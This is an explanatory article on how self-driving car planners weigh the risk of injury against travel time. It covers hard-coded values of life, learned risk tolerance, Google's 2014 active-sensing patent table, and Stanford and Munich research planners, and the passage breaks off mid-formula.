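# Hard-coded values of human life and learned risk tolerance in self-driving cars

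## How a driving planner trades risk against time

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for some or all of a journey. The software can avoid all risk only by not driving. Slowing down, keeping a wider gap or waiting longer at a junction makes the car less likely to hurt anyone, but also lengthens the journey. Every self-driving system therefore balances the risk of injury against goods such as time and comfort, whether or not anyone chose that balance deliberately.

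Engineers have two main ways to set the balance between risk and time. They can assign a death or an injury a sum of money or a number of penalty points, which the software weighs against the time lost. This number is a hard-coded value, meaning that a person has written it into the system and can read and change it. Alternatively, they can train the software on recorded driving or in simulation until it drives acceptably. The balance then results from the training, and no single number in the car corresponds to it. Many systems combine the two methods.

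### What the planner does

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Other software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of nearby objects, with a position and speed for each. A conventional planner uses this list to generate a large set of candidate paths, such as staying in the lane at the present speed, braking gently in the lane, or moving half a metre to the left. It predicts where other road users may go, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each. It then scores every candidate against those predictions and picks the best. The car follows the chosen path for a fraction of a second, then the cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

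Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (Brookings Institution, 2018) describes the mathematics behind this kind of repeated choice. A chess program has complete information about the board, so its task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. A car has much less information about the street because its sensors have limited range, a van can hide a child, and the scene changes while the computer processes the readings. Roff therefore expects self-driving cars to rely on a variant, the partially observed Markov decision process, in which the software chooses actions based on a "belief" (a probability for each state the world might be in).

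Solving such problems exactly takes more computing power than a moving car has available. Engineers therefore simplify them, and as Roff points out, the resulting system is not guaranteed to act in the best possible way by its own measure. Two cars with the same stated priorities may drive differently because their engineers simplified the problem differently.

### A written number or a trained tolerance

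To choose between a slow path and a fast one, the planner has to put danger and delay on the same scale. A cost function does this. It is a formula that gives each possible path a score, so that the planner can pick the cheapest. Risk enters the formula as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad the harm would be. A very simple cost function looks like this:

cost of a path = (V × chance of a death) + (value of time × time taken) + (penalty for discomfort)

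V is the value the designers put on preventing one death. The higher V is, the more often the planner chooses the slow path. Real cost functions have many more terms, including ones for lesser injuries, harsh braking and straying towards the edge of the lane, but the principle is the same.

The terms in the cost function can be in any unit. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of one billion points for a fatal collision and one point for a second of delay. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, a second is worth about $0.0056, and the fatal collision has a price of about $5.6 million, though the engineer may never have thought of it that way. Only the ratio between the penalties affects the car's behaviour, so any cost function that includes both death and delay contains an implicit value of life.

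The trained alternative replaces the formula with a policy, a function that turns what the car perceives into driving actions. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the software drives repeatedly, usually in simulation, and collects a reward, a score that includes penalties for collisions. After each batch of driving, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training aims to maximise the total reward over time rather than the immediate reward. Roff illustrates this with a tired author who could nap now but will get more sleep overall by drinking a coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

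The collision penalty in a reward differs from other hard-coded values. A person usually writes it, but it only partly determines how the finished car behaves. Training algorithms normally discount future rewards, for example by one per cent for each step. At ten steps a second, a collision three seconds away then counts for only about 74 per cent of the written penalty. The car's behaviour also depends on the simulator. If simulated pedestrians rarely step out from behind buses, the policy gets little practice at anticipating them, however large the penalty for hitting one. A policy that learns by imitating human drivers may have no collision penalty at all.

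The reward is also used only during training, and the car on the road carries only the trained weights. Those weights determine its learned risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk the policy accepts for a given gain. Because this tolerance is not stored as one readable number, an engineer cannot change it by editing a line of code. The engineer has to change the data or the reward, retrain the policy, and test whether the car's behaviour has changed as intended.

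The learned design still depends on human choices. Roff observes that engineers must decide how to rank or trade off conflicting objectives, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable, and that the choice of mathematical method favours some behaviour over others. Roff sees little sense in treating the car as having a moral duty, and thinks it far more sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

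### The value of a statistical life

Anyone who wants to write down V will find that governments have been using such a number for decades. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people or governments will give up for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Economists obtain it by division:

VSL = average willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 for a safety measure that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The measure would prevent one death in the group on average, and the group would pay $14.2 million for it, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million.

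The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes two sources of evidence on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can survey people about a hypothetical reduction in risk, or they can observe what people do in labour and consumer markets. In the labour market, they look for extra pay in dangerous work. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more, the workers who take it are accepting risk at a rate of $14.2 million per expected death. In consumer markets, researchers look at how much extra buyers pay for safer products. Both methods have weaknesses. Survey respondents are not spending real money, and workers may misjudge the dangers of a job or have no better offer.

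American officials base the value of a statistical life on observed behaviour. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) begins with the point that safety already affects private decisions such as job choices and consumer purchases. The newest official figure, from the department's since-updated *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, effective from 20 March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The method has not changed since then, and the 56 per cent increase is due entirely to rising prices and real incomes. A planner with the 2012 figure hard-coded would now value lives at less than two-thirds of the official rate.

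Britain uses a much lower figure. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the then roads minister put the value of preventing a fatality at £1.75 million in 2010 prices (Vere 2021, *Transport Select Committee Inquiry*). The Treasury has this figure raised every year in line with inflation and real income growth, according to a written answer to Parliament (Trott 2024, *Roads*). The West Yorkshire Combined Authority's *Road deaths and injuries in West Yorkshire and nationally* puts the cost to society of each road death at £2.5 million. That is $3.3 million at about $1.34 to the pound, or roughly a quarter of the American figure.

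British officials once valued a death or injury mainly by the economic output lost. *The economic evaluation of the risk to human life and health*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research (the REF), credits work at Newcastle University with shifting the basis to what people would pay to prevent deaths. The values used in transport planning also include medical costs and an amount for pain, grief and suffering, according to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal*.

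A VSL is a value for small changes in the risk of death, which is how the Health and Safety Executive's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* defines the British figure. The calculation applies to small risks spread over many strangers and does not give the price of a known person's life. Someone who would accept $142 to run an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $14.2 million to be killed, and rescuers do not stop digging for a trapped miner when the bill passes the official figure. Vere similarly told the committee that the department treats its number as one of several inputs to a business case, not as a limit on what it will spend on a road to save a life.

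The number is also an average. In the talk *Risk Management*, the American transport engineer Goodall (2017) notes that governments rarely adjust it for particular groups. Attempts to do so meet resistance. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult value for children, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that this had "no sound rationale" (cited in a Federal Register notice, 2026).

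### Working out the implied value of life

A planner can take a value of a statistical life (VSL) as an input. The same arithmetic can also start from a car's behaviour and give the VSL that would explain it.

Consider a car that could slow down to lower the chance of killing someone. By the cost function above, and leaving comfort aside, slowing is worthwhile when

V × (fall in the chance of death) > cost of the time lost

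Divide both sides by the fall in the chance of death, and the break-even point appears:

break-even V = cost of the time lost ÷ fall in the chance of death

This is the implied value of life: the value of life at which a car's observed choice between risk and time would be break-even.

In an invented example, a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a parked bus that could hide a pedestrian, and it can slow to 30 km/h for the 30 metres alongside. Those 30 metres take 2.16 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.60 seconds at 30 km/h, so slowing down adds 1.44 seconds, ignoring the time spent braking and speeding up again. Goodall reports that drivers' behaviour on toll lanes with changing prices suggests they value their time at about $20 an hour. At that rate, 1.44 seconds is worth 0.8 cents.

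Suppose slowing cuts the chance of a death by 1.5 in a billion. That figure combines the chance that someone steps out, the chance that the car hits them and the chance that the impact kills them. Slowing reduces the last two, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 30 km/h it is about 36 per cent of what it is at 50 km/h. The break-even value of a life is $0.008 divided by 1.5 in a billion, or about $5.3 million.

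| Value of life in the planner | Worth of the reduced risk | Cost of the lost time | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.003 | $0.008 | Keeps its speed |
| $5.3 million | $0.008 | $0.008 | Break-even |
| $13 million | $0.0195 | $0.008 | Slows down |

A planner that uses the current American value of life would slow down. One that uses the British value of £2.5 million, or about $3.3 million, would not. This holds even with a British value of time, which Goodall gives as £11.21 an hour, or about $15, because the break-even value of life falls only to $4.0 million. Two cars with identical sensors and predictions would therefore pass the same bus at different speeds if their designers used different governments' figures.

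The risk reduction in the example is large for such a short stretch of road. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), there were 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles on British roads in 2024, or a risk of about 0.09 in a billion over an average 30 metres. Even if slowing removed all of that risk, the break-even value would be around $90 million, which is higher than any official figure. The method therefore recommends slowing only where the danger is well above average, which may include passing a parked bus with people around it but not driving down an empty street.

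Leaving out injuries makes caution look less worthwhile than it is. British police recorded more than 17 serious injuries for every death in 2024. The American approach values an injury as a fraction of a life. The scale Goodall reproduces runs from 0.3 per cent for a minor injury (for example, a shallow cut) through 10.5 per cent for a serious injury (an open fracture of the upper arm) to 59.3 per cent for a critical injury (a ruptured liver). If slowing past the bus prevented ten of those serious injuries for each death it prevented, the benefit would roughly double and the break-even value would fall from $5.3 million to $2.6 million.

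An outside observer can infer only a limit on V from a single manoeuvre. A car that slows past the bus behaves as if V were at least $5.3 million, and one that does not slow behaves as if V were at most that amount. To narrow the range, the observer needs many manoeuvres with different risks and delays.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation requires the probabilities the car itself used. Without them, an observer cannot tell a low value of life from a poor estimate of danger. Suppose the software wrongly put the benefit of slowing at 0.1 in a billion instead of 1.5. Its break-even value would then be $80 million, and even a planner with V set at $13 million would not slow down. An observer using the correct probability would conclude that the designers had valued life below $5.3 million, when the fault was in the car's perception or prediction.

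A trained policy may not have a single implied value of life. Imagine that a policy slows past the bus but keeps its speed past a tall hedge, where the delay is the same and slowing would cut the chance of death by 3 in a billion. The first choice implies a value of at least $5.3 million and the second a value of at most $2.7 million, so no single V fits both. This could happen if training included many buses and few hedges. Each implied value would still describe its own manoeuvre accurately, but an average over all the manoeuvres would not describe any of them.

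### Why not trolley dilemmas?

Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has largely concerned whom a car should hit when it must hit someone, rather than how it should trade risk against time. That question is adapted from the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

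Roff argues that the trolley problem is a poor model of what the software does. The bystander makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, while the car makes a long series of choices based on probabilities, and each choice changes the options available a moment later. To learn an answer to the dilemma, a policy would also have to practise it hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would first have to specify which outcome counted as right, which philosophers have not agreed on. Surveys can establish what people think the car should do, but as Roff says, this may differ from what morality requires.

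The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the dilemmas because he thinks they isolate real questions, such as whether the number of victims matters. He adds that programmers, unlike a startled driver, have time to think about the answer in advance. Goodall also finds the dilemmas useful in surveys, because a more realistic scenario encourages participants to invent a way of avoiding the crash. Lin has a point about responsibility. In an emergency, a planner's cost function will determine what the car does, even if the designers never considered the case. But the same cost function also determines how the car passes a parked bus, which happens far more often than an unavoidable crash.

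Goodall argues that all driving creates risk, and that decisions about how to measure and distribute it have an ethical side even when nothing goes wrong. Following distance is an example. Most American driving courses recommend a gap of two to four seconds, while Audi's adaptive cruise control offers 1 to 3.6 seconds. Goodall cites calculations by Le Vine and colleagues on a legal rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Depending on what an automated car may assume about the braking of the vehicle ahead, the rule leads to gaps of either 2.21 to 2.63 seconds or 0.29 to 0.88 seconds. The longer gaps allow 1,367 vehicles an hour in each lane and the shorter ones 4,108, so an assumption that looks technical can triple a motorway's capacity and change the danger to everyone on it.

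How a car brakes affects who carries the risk. In the 19 months before February 2016, Google's test cars had 12 crashes, and in seven of them another vehicle struck the car from behind. Goodall mentions several possible explanations, including that the cars did not slow down the way drivers expected. A car could brake more gently when someone is close behind, but it would then stop nearer to whatever is in front. How gently it should brake depends on how its designers weigh the safety of its passengers against that of the people in the following car, and on whether a driver who follows too closely deserves less protection. Speed limits pose a similar problem. Google has acknowledged that its cars sometimes exceeded them, arguing that matching the surrounding traffic is safer.

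### Transparency, accountability and consistency

Either design can produce a careful or a reckless car, so watching how a car drives in ordinary conditions is not enough to compare the designs. Three tests help with the comparison.

Transparency is whether an outsider can find out what trade-off the car makes. Anyone with access to the code can easily read a hard-coded V, but that does little for the public if the company keeps the code secret. With a trained policy, even the engineers have to infer the trade-off from the car's behaviour, with all the difficulties described above.

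Accountability means that an identifiable person or body can be made to justify the trade-off and answer for its results. Goodall argues that engineers and other experts should estimate the probabilities, while a separate group of elected officials, regulators and juries should decide how much each harm counts. A hard-coded value makes that division possible, at least in principle, since a regulator could set V and leave the predictions to the company. A trained policy mixes predictions and values in the same weights, so there is no separate number for a regulator to set. A hard-coded value also has problems. Goodall warns that cost-benefit analysis suits large, slow decisions, that its results often need human guidance, and that it often horrifies the public. A planner applies it many times a second without human guidance, and a company that puts a value on life may have to explain the figure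 to a jury.

A car is consistent if it makes the same trade-off in situations that carry the same risk and the same gain. It can still drive at different speeds on different streets, because streets differ in danger. The policy that slowed for the bus and ignored the hedge is inconsistent. A planner with a single V is more likely to be consistent, but only if its estimates of danger are equally good in both places.

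## Google's 2014 patent and its table of risk numbers

Google published an early set of hard-coded values for harm in a patent. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe how a self-driving car could decide whether to take a small risk to see better. They filed the application in May 2012, and the US patent office granted it as number 8,781,669 in July 2014.

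The inventors call such a move active sensing. A car might slow down until the vehicle beside it no longer hides a speed-limit sign, change position to pick up a GPS satellite, or zoom in with a camera. Each move brings information, but it may also cause a crash, disrupt the route or annoy the passengers. The method scores the information and the possible harms, then subtracts the harm score from the information score.

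### The car behind the truck

In the patent's worked example, a car has stopped behind a large truck at a junction. The truck partly hides the traffic light, and the car could pull into the left-hand lane for a better view.

The software first calculates the value of a better view of the traffic light. Knowing the state of the light for certain is worth 100 points. The car has a 60 per cent chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90 per cent chance from the left-hand lane, so moving there is worth 90 − 60 = 30 points.

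It then calculates the risk cost. For each bad event, it multiplies a magnitude, which represents how bad the event would be, by the probability that the move would cause it. The result is a penalty.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
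| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car is going straight on, the penalties add up to 8:

score = information gain − risk cost = 30 − 8 = 22

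In the example, the threshold for acting is 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car plans to turn right, the risk cost rises to 58, the score falls to −28, and the car stays behind the truck.

### What the magnitudes imply

The ratio between two magnitudes sets how much one harm counts relative to another. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and spoiling a turn has a magnitude of 50, so one pedestrian collision counts as much as 2,000 spoiled turns. A 0.05 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore counts the same as certainly having to reroute. If a fleet faced that choice 10,000 times a day and always protected its turn, it would avoid 10,000 detours and hit about five pedestrians daily.

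A regulator or a passenger would be very unlikely to endorse that rate. If a missed turn delays the passenger by two minutes, worth about $0.67 at $20 an hour, the rate implies a price of about $1,300 for a pedestrian collision. If one such collision in ten is fatal, the implied value of life is at most $13,000, compared with the official American value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million. To match the official figure on these assumptions, the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian would have to be more than 100 million.

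In the patent's example, this low rate causes no problem, because the danger to the pedestrian and the spoiled turn both count against changing lanes. But when the car plans to turn, the turn accounts for 50 of the 58 points and the four kinds of crash together for only 6.5, so the car stays in its lane mainly to avoid inconvenience. The rate would become dangerous if avoiding one harm meant risking the other, for example if the car could make its turn only by squeezing past people at the kerb.

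The same arithmetic shows how much risk to pedestrians the car would accept for a better view. With no turn planned, the other penalties total 7 points, so the score stays above 10 as long as the pedestrian penalty is below 13. A penalty of 13 corresponds to a 0.013 per cent chance of hitting someone, or about 1 in 7,700.

Hard-coding the magnitude of a harm does not by itself fix that limit, which also depends on features that have nothing to do with pedestrians. Teller and Lombrozo add a second use for the view of the light, in software that estimates how long the light will stay red and points the camera elsewhere in the meantime. This adds 15 points, raising the information gain to 45 and the acceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian to 0.028 per cent, or about 1 in 3,600. The camera feature would more than double the risk the car may impose on a pedestrian, even though the magnitude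 assigned to hitting one stays the same.

A critic can work all this out because the patent lists its numbers, whereas a trained policy has no such table to read. Readers can also catch mistakes. Waiting behind a truck carries some risk too, so the patent offers a variant that counts only the change in risk, described as the risk in the current position minus the risk in the new one. If these are 2 and 8, the change is −6, and subtracting it from an information gain of 30 gives a score of 36, so the more dangerous lane earns extra points. This is presumably a drafting error, since the correct order, new risk minus current risk, gives 24.

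### How far the table can be trusted

Teller and Lombrozo say the details of the example are only illustrative. The patent's claims, which define what Google can stop others from doing, cover the multiplying, adding and subtracting but contain none of the table's figures.

The probabilities are as unrealistic as the magnitudes. The four crash probabilities add up to about 0.05 per cent, or one crash for every 2,000 lane changes. The typical American driver crashes once every 160,000 miles, according to *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016). A car that made one such lane change per mile would crash about 80 times as often. The table therefore overstates the chance of a crash and understates how bad hitting a pedestrian would be. These errors partly cancel out when probability and magnitude are multiplied, which may be why the penalties look reasonable at first.

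The table also assigns a single magnitude to hitting a pedestrian, whether the person is bruised or killed, although the official American values for those outcomes differ by a factor of more than 300. It doesn't account for speed either, so if a planner applied the table literally, braking before an unavoidable collision would not reduce the magnitude.

Some of the magnitudes would reflect interests other than safety. The inventors suggest that hitting a police car or an ambulance might have a larger magnitude than hitting another vehicle, but they don't explain why. They also count annoying passengers, including those in other cars, as a bad event. Someone would have to decide how many annoyed passengers equal one injured pedestrian. The patent does not assign that decision to anyone, so no identifiable person has to justify the numbers, even though they are readable.

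The patent also doesn't show whether Google's cars used the table of risks, since Google may patent an idea without using it. In 2016 the company patented a sticky coating for car bonnets, meant to hold on to a pedestrian after an impact. A spokesperson said that patent did not mean Google would go ahead with the idea, according to Streetsblog's *Google Patents Flypaper to Save Pedestrians by Sticking Them to Car Hoods* (2016).

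### Reactions to the table

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) has the fullest discussion of the table, which it reprints with the warning that the magnitudes are "merely examples". Goodall considers the method more transparent than machine learning and easier to adjust. After a crash, investigators could ask for the car's calculations and trace why it moved. Engineers could update the probabilities from experience and change the magnitudes to suit public preferences.

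The method also always recommends an action, which strict rules may not do. In Goodall's example, a car must avoid pedestrians first, other vehicles second and objects third. It might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would lead to a much milder crash.

According to Goodall, the magnitudes can follow an explicit principle, such as counting every human life equally, or engineers can adjust them until the car drives in a way that seems reasonable. The second approach is much less transparent. If engineers raised the pedestrian magnitude from 100,000 to 300,000 because test cars were passing too close to people, an outsider could mistake the new figure for a judgement of how bad a collision is, when the engineers chose it because it produced acceptable driving in those tests.

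Goodall also doubts that anyone can fill in the table well. Crashes are so rare that collecting plausible probabilities for each situation will take a long time, even with data from many automated cars. The magnitudes are even harder to estimate, because insurers know what damaged property costs but there is no comparable record for injuries and deaths. Goodall warns against software that substitutes court settlements and uses them to set how much room a car gives pedestrians in each district, because the car would pass closer to people in poor neighbourhoods if people there had settled for less.

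In later slides on the patent, Goodall adds that the calculation should account for uncertainty. In the truck example, the car changes lanes because the estimated chance of hitting a pedestrian is only 1 in 100,000. If the true chance were 13 times higher, the correct decision using the table's numbers would be to stay in the lane, and an error of that size is easy to make when estimating the chance of such a rare event.

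A sum of penalties also ignores who bears the risk. Goodall illustrates this with another patent that Google received on the same day, in which a car between a truck and a small car moves away from the truck and towards the small car. This lowers the total expected harm, presumably because hitting the small car would be less severe. But it shifts risk onto the small car's occupants without their consent, and across a whole fleet, even a slight shift would lead to additional crashes.

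Goodall also proposes that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain, as it does for a trapped miner. In the table, the penalty for a pedestrian collision rises only in proportion to its probability, from 1 point at 0.001 per cent to 1,000 points at 1 per cent. Goodall's change would bring the planner closer to ordinary moral feeling but make it somewhat less consistent. Ten manoeuvres that each carried a 0.1 per cent chance of killing someone would receive a smaller total penalty than one manoeuvre with a 1 per cent chance, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

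*Building Morality Into Machines*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, presents the patent as a glimpse of how an automated system might rank practical, ethical and legal considerations. The article reports the four crash magnitudes correctly, but it also says the car would treat a collision with a police car or fire truck as riskier than one with a pedestrian. The patent ranks emergency vehicles only above other vehicles, and hitting a pedestrian has the highest magnitude in its table.

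Bryce Pilz, a law professor quoted in the article, expects that agreeing on such scores will require input from many sources and that people will almost certainly never reach full consensus. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology academic, doubts that engineers can program a response to every event and expects machine learning to adjust the algorithm over time. People can have the debate Pilz expects only if they can see the scores. If Wadhwa is right and training changes the scores, the public would be debating values that no person had chosen.

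Readable risk numbers can also be used against a self-driving car's developer in court. Google's Peter Norvig told a conference in 2015 that the defence could not claim ignorance of how such a car made its decision, because the code can be read, as Fortune (2015) reported. Norvig doubted it would help to argue that a decision was right 999 times out of 1,000, because the opposing lawyer would reply that the case was about the one time it was wrong. If the car used a table like Google's, that lawyer could also ask why hitting a pedestrian was rated 2,000 times as bad as missing a turn.

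### Later versions under Waymo

Google's 2015 continuation of the patent, under the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), repeats the table unchanged but lets the software choose how far to move as well as whether to move. If a full lane change is too risky, the software can evaluate a smaller movement that reveals less of the traffic light. It repeats the calculation until the risk cost falls below a limit or no further adjustment is worthwhile. The limit rises with the expected information gain, so the car can accept more risk for a more useful view.

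The rights later passed to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. Waymo obtained another patent in August 2022, again with Teller and Lombrozo (2022) as the inventors, and Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC* lists another from January 2025. Waymo evidently still thought the method worth protecting more than a decade after the first application. This is weak evidence about how its cars drive, particularly because Waymo (2026) now prefers to let data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant, though it also rejects a single black box.

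## Two research planners with written ethical weights

Google's patent did not specify who should choose the numbers in its table. Researchers at Stanford University and the Technical University of Munich have since built planners and made the choice of weights part of their research. The Stanford engineers translated human values such as safety into terms that a planner can calculate. The Munich group encoded principles for sharing risk among road users in a cost function. Both planners rank harms with numbers that a person can read, though neither assigns a monetary value to a life.

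### Costs and constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish two ways of writing a value into a planner. It can be a cost, a term in the cost function that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, or a constraint, which the planner may not violate whatever the gain. They compare costs to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to deontology, which judges actions by rules.

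Their simplest cost function is for steering:

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

Raising C₂ makes the car steer gently but drift from its path, while lowering it makes the car follow the path closely with sharper movements. Both outcomes are acceptable, so engineers can use a cost to balance them. For collisions, Gerdes and Thornton think the planner should instead consider only paths that avoid one, however sharp the steering. An engineer could make a collision a million times as costly as a jerk of the wheel, but such extreme ratios can make the calculation unstable and the driving abrupt. They also make it less clear that avoiding a collision comes first.

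Constraints can conflict. If a car can avoid a crash only by crossing a double yellow line, a planner that forbids both has no permitted path. Engineers therefore use soft constraints, which hold as long as some path satisfies all of them. When none does, the software replaces each constraint with a very high cost, and the sizes of these costs determine what the car hits in an emergency. Gerdes and Thornton would make the cost highest for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, lower for another vehicle and lowest for an object.

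This order ranks collisions by type, not by how badly anyone would be hurt, because the car cannot reliably predict injuries from its sensor data. The car might therefore wreck a vehicle to avoid bruising a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton accept this, since such collisions should be very rare and the public might prefer a clear rule.

They treat most traffic law as a cost, as human drivers do when they cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van. In their simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road, and only the treatment of the lane boundaries varies. When the boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, adding to the blockage. When crossing the centre line has a low cost, as in a passing zone, the car drives round the obstacle on the left if nothing is coming. If the left lane is too dangerous, it can use the shoulder.

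### Stanford's hidden crosswalk

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, used value sensitive design to plan a car's speed as it approaches a crosswalk hidden by another vehicle. In this method, engineers identify the people a system affects, ask what they value, turn those values into technical specifications, then test and revise the result. The Stanford group, which included Gerdes and the decision theorist Mykel Kochenderfer, worked with the values of safety, legality and mobility.

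Thornton (2018), *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, describes an early version in detail. A separate controller steers the car around the obstructing vehicle, and the decision model sets only the speed, from 0 to 100 per cent of the desired speed in steps of ten. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process whose state consists of the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. It treats the speed and position as known and estimates the probability that a pedestrian is crossing. It updates that probability based on how much of the road the car's laser scanner cannot see and whether the car's software detects a pedestrian.

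Thornton wrote the rewards by hand:

| Event | Points | Main value served |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of the path | +100 | Mobility |
| The car keeps moving while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Safety and legality |
| The car exceeds 6 m/s (22 km/h) when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | Safety |

The last penalty is meant to be orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision, but the list has no separate collision penalty. The largest penalty, for failing to yield, is only ten times as large as the last one. A car that failed to yield to a pedestrian would lose the same number of points whether it crept past the person or ran them over.

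A simplified calculation shows how the weights affect speed. Suppose that waiting one step reduces the reward for finishing by 5 per cent, or 5 points. The expected penalty for moving is 50 points multiplied by the car's estimate of the chance that someone is crossing, so the car should move when that chance is below 10 per cent. If the designers doubled the 50-point penalty to 100, the car would wait until the chance fell below 5 per cent.

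The belief matters as much as the penalty. Thornton's car starts with a uniform belief, which treats a pedestrian as equally likely to be present or absent. In the simplified calculation, the car would then lose 25 points by moving and 5 by waiting, so it would wait even if the designers halved the penalty.

In simulation, the car was indeed too cautious. Thornton compared it with a simple baseline that slowed in proportion to how much of the road was hidden. With a pedestrian behind the obstructing vehicle, the baseline car slowed down, sped up again too early and narrowly missed the person. The car with the decision model slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the obstruction, because at that speed its steering controller did not look far enough ahead to find a way round. When the pedestrian was in plain view, the same car barely got past the obstruction but stopped correctly at the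 crosswalk. Thornton mainly proposed repairing the model of what the car can observe, and did not single out the rewards.

Another limitation is that the method of solving the model assumes the car will know the full state of the world at the next step. The car therefore never has a reason to move just to see better, which is the manoeuvre Google's patent dealt with.

The group later ran a version of the controller on a real car on a closed course. Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two rounds of design. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, give the reward from the dissertation as a sum of four terms:

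reward = legality + safety + efficiency + smoothness

The first two encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. Efficiency encourages speed when nobody is there, and smoothness discourages abrupt changes in acceleration.

Kapania and colleagues compared this design with their own rule-based controller, which switches between driving normally, yielding, braking hard and speeding up to clear the crosswalk. In 1,500 simulated crossings, half with each method, both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. The Stanford design could brake earlier and more gently, but it slowed even for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, because they might still step out. The rule-based car kept its speed until the pedestrian moved, which Kapania and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency. Whether it is a gain overall depends on how heavily to weigh a small chance of someone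 stepping out against a few seconds of delay.

### Are Stanford's weights consistent?

The comparison also revealed an inconsistency in how the Stanford model treats pedestrians. To keep the calculation manageable, the model records only whether a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. It therefore uses the same weights and policy for someone stepping off the nearest kerb and someone starting from the far side of the road, although the far pedestrian is in less danger because they have more time before reaching the car's path.

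A legality term can make a car drive differently in places that are equally dangerous. Kapania and colleagues note that nine American states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in an uncontrolled crosswalk, while nineteen others require them only to yield. Their controller would wait for a pedestrian to clear the whole crosswalk in California, but only the car's half of it in Louisiana.

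Assumptions about hidden people also act like weights. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Maurer (2023) derives a speed limit for passing parked vehicles from assumptions about a pedestrian who may be behind them, and notes that such design decisions directly affect the risk to pedestrians. An engineer who assumes that people seldom step out makes the car drive faster without changing any penalty.

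To address who should choose the weights, Thornton draws on virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, while an ambulance might keep a wider distance from pedestrians. They hope that written costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss priorities openly, though in the research itself the engineers chose the weights. Gerdes has since argued that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023).

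### How the Munich planner scores a path

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out to share risk fairly in all traffic situations. They published the code for their planner, which works in four steps.

The planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. A neural network predicts where the others will go, as a most likely path with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. The planner uses this prediction to calculate p, the probability of a collision. It then multiplies p by H, the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1, to get the risk.

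The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this change is

Δv(A) = m(B) ÷ [m(A) + m(B)] × √[v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α]

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction assigns most of the change to the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.5 km/h and the car's by only 2.5 km/h. The planner then converts the change into harm:

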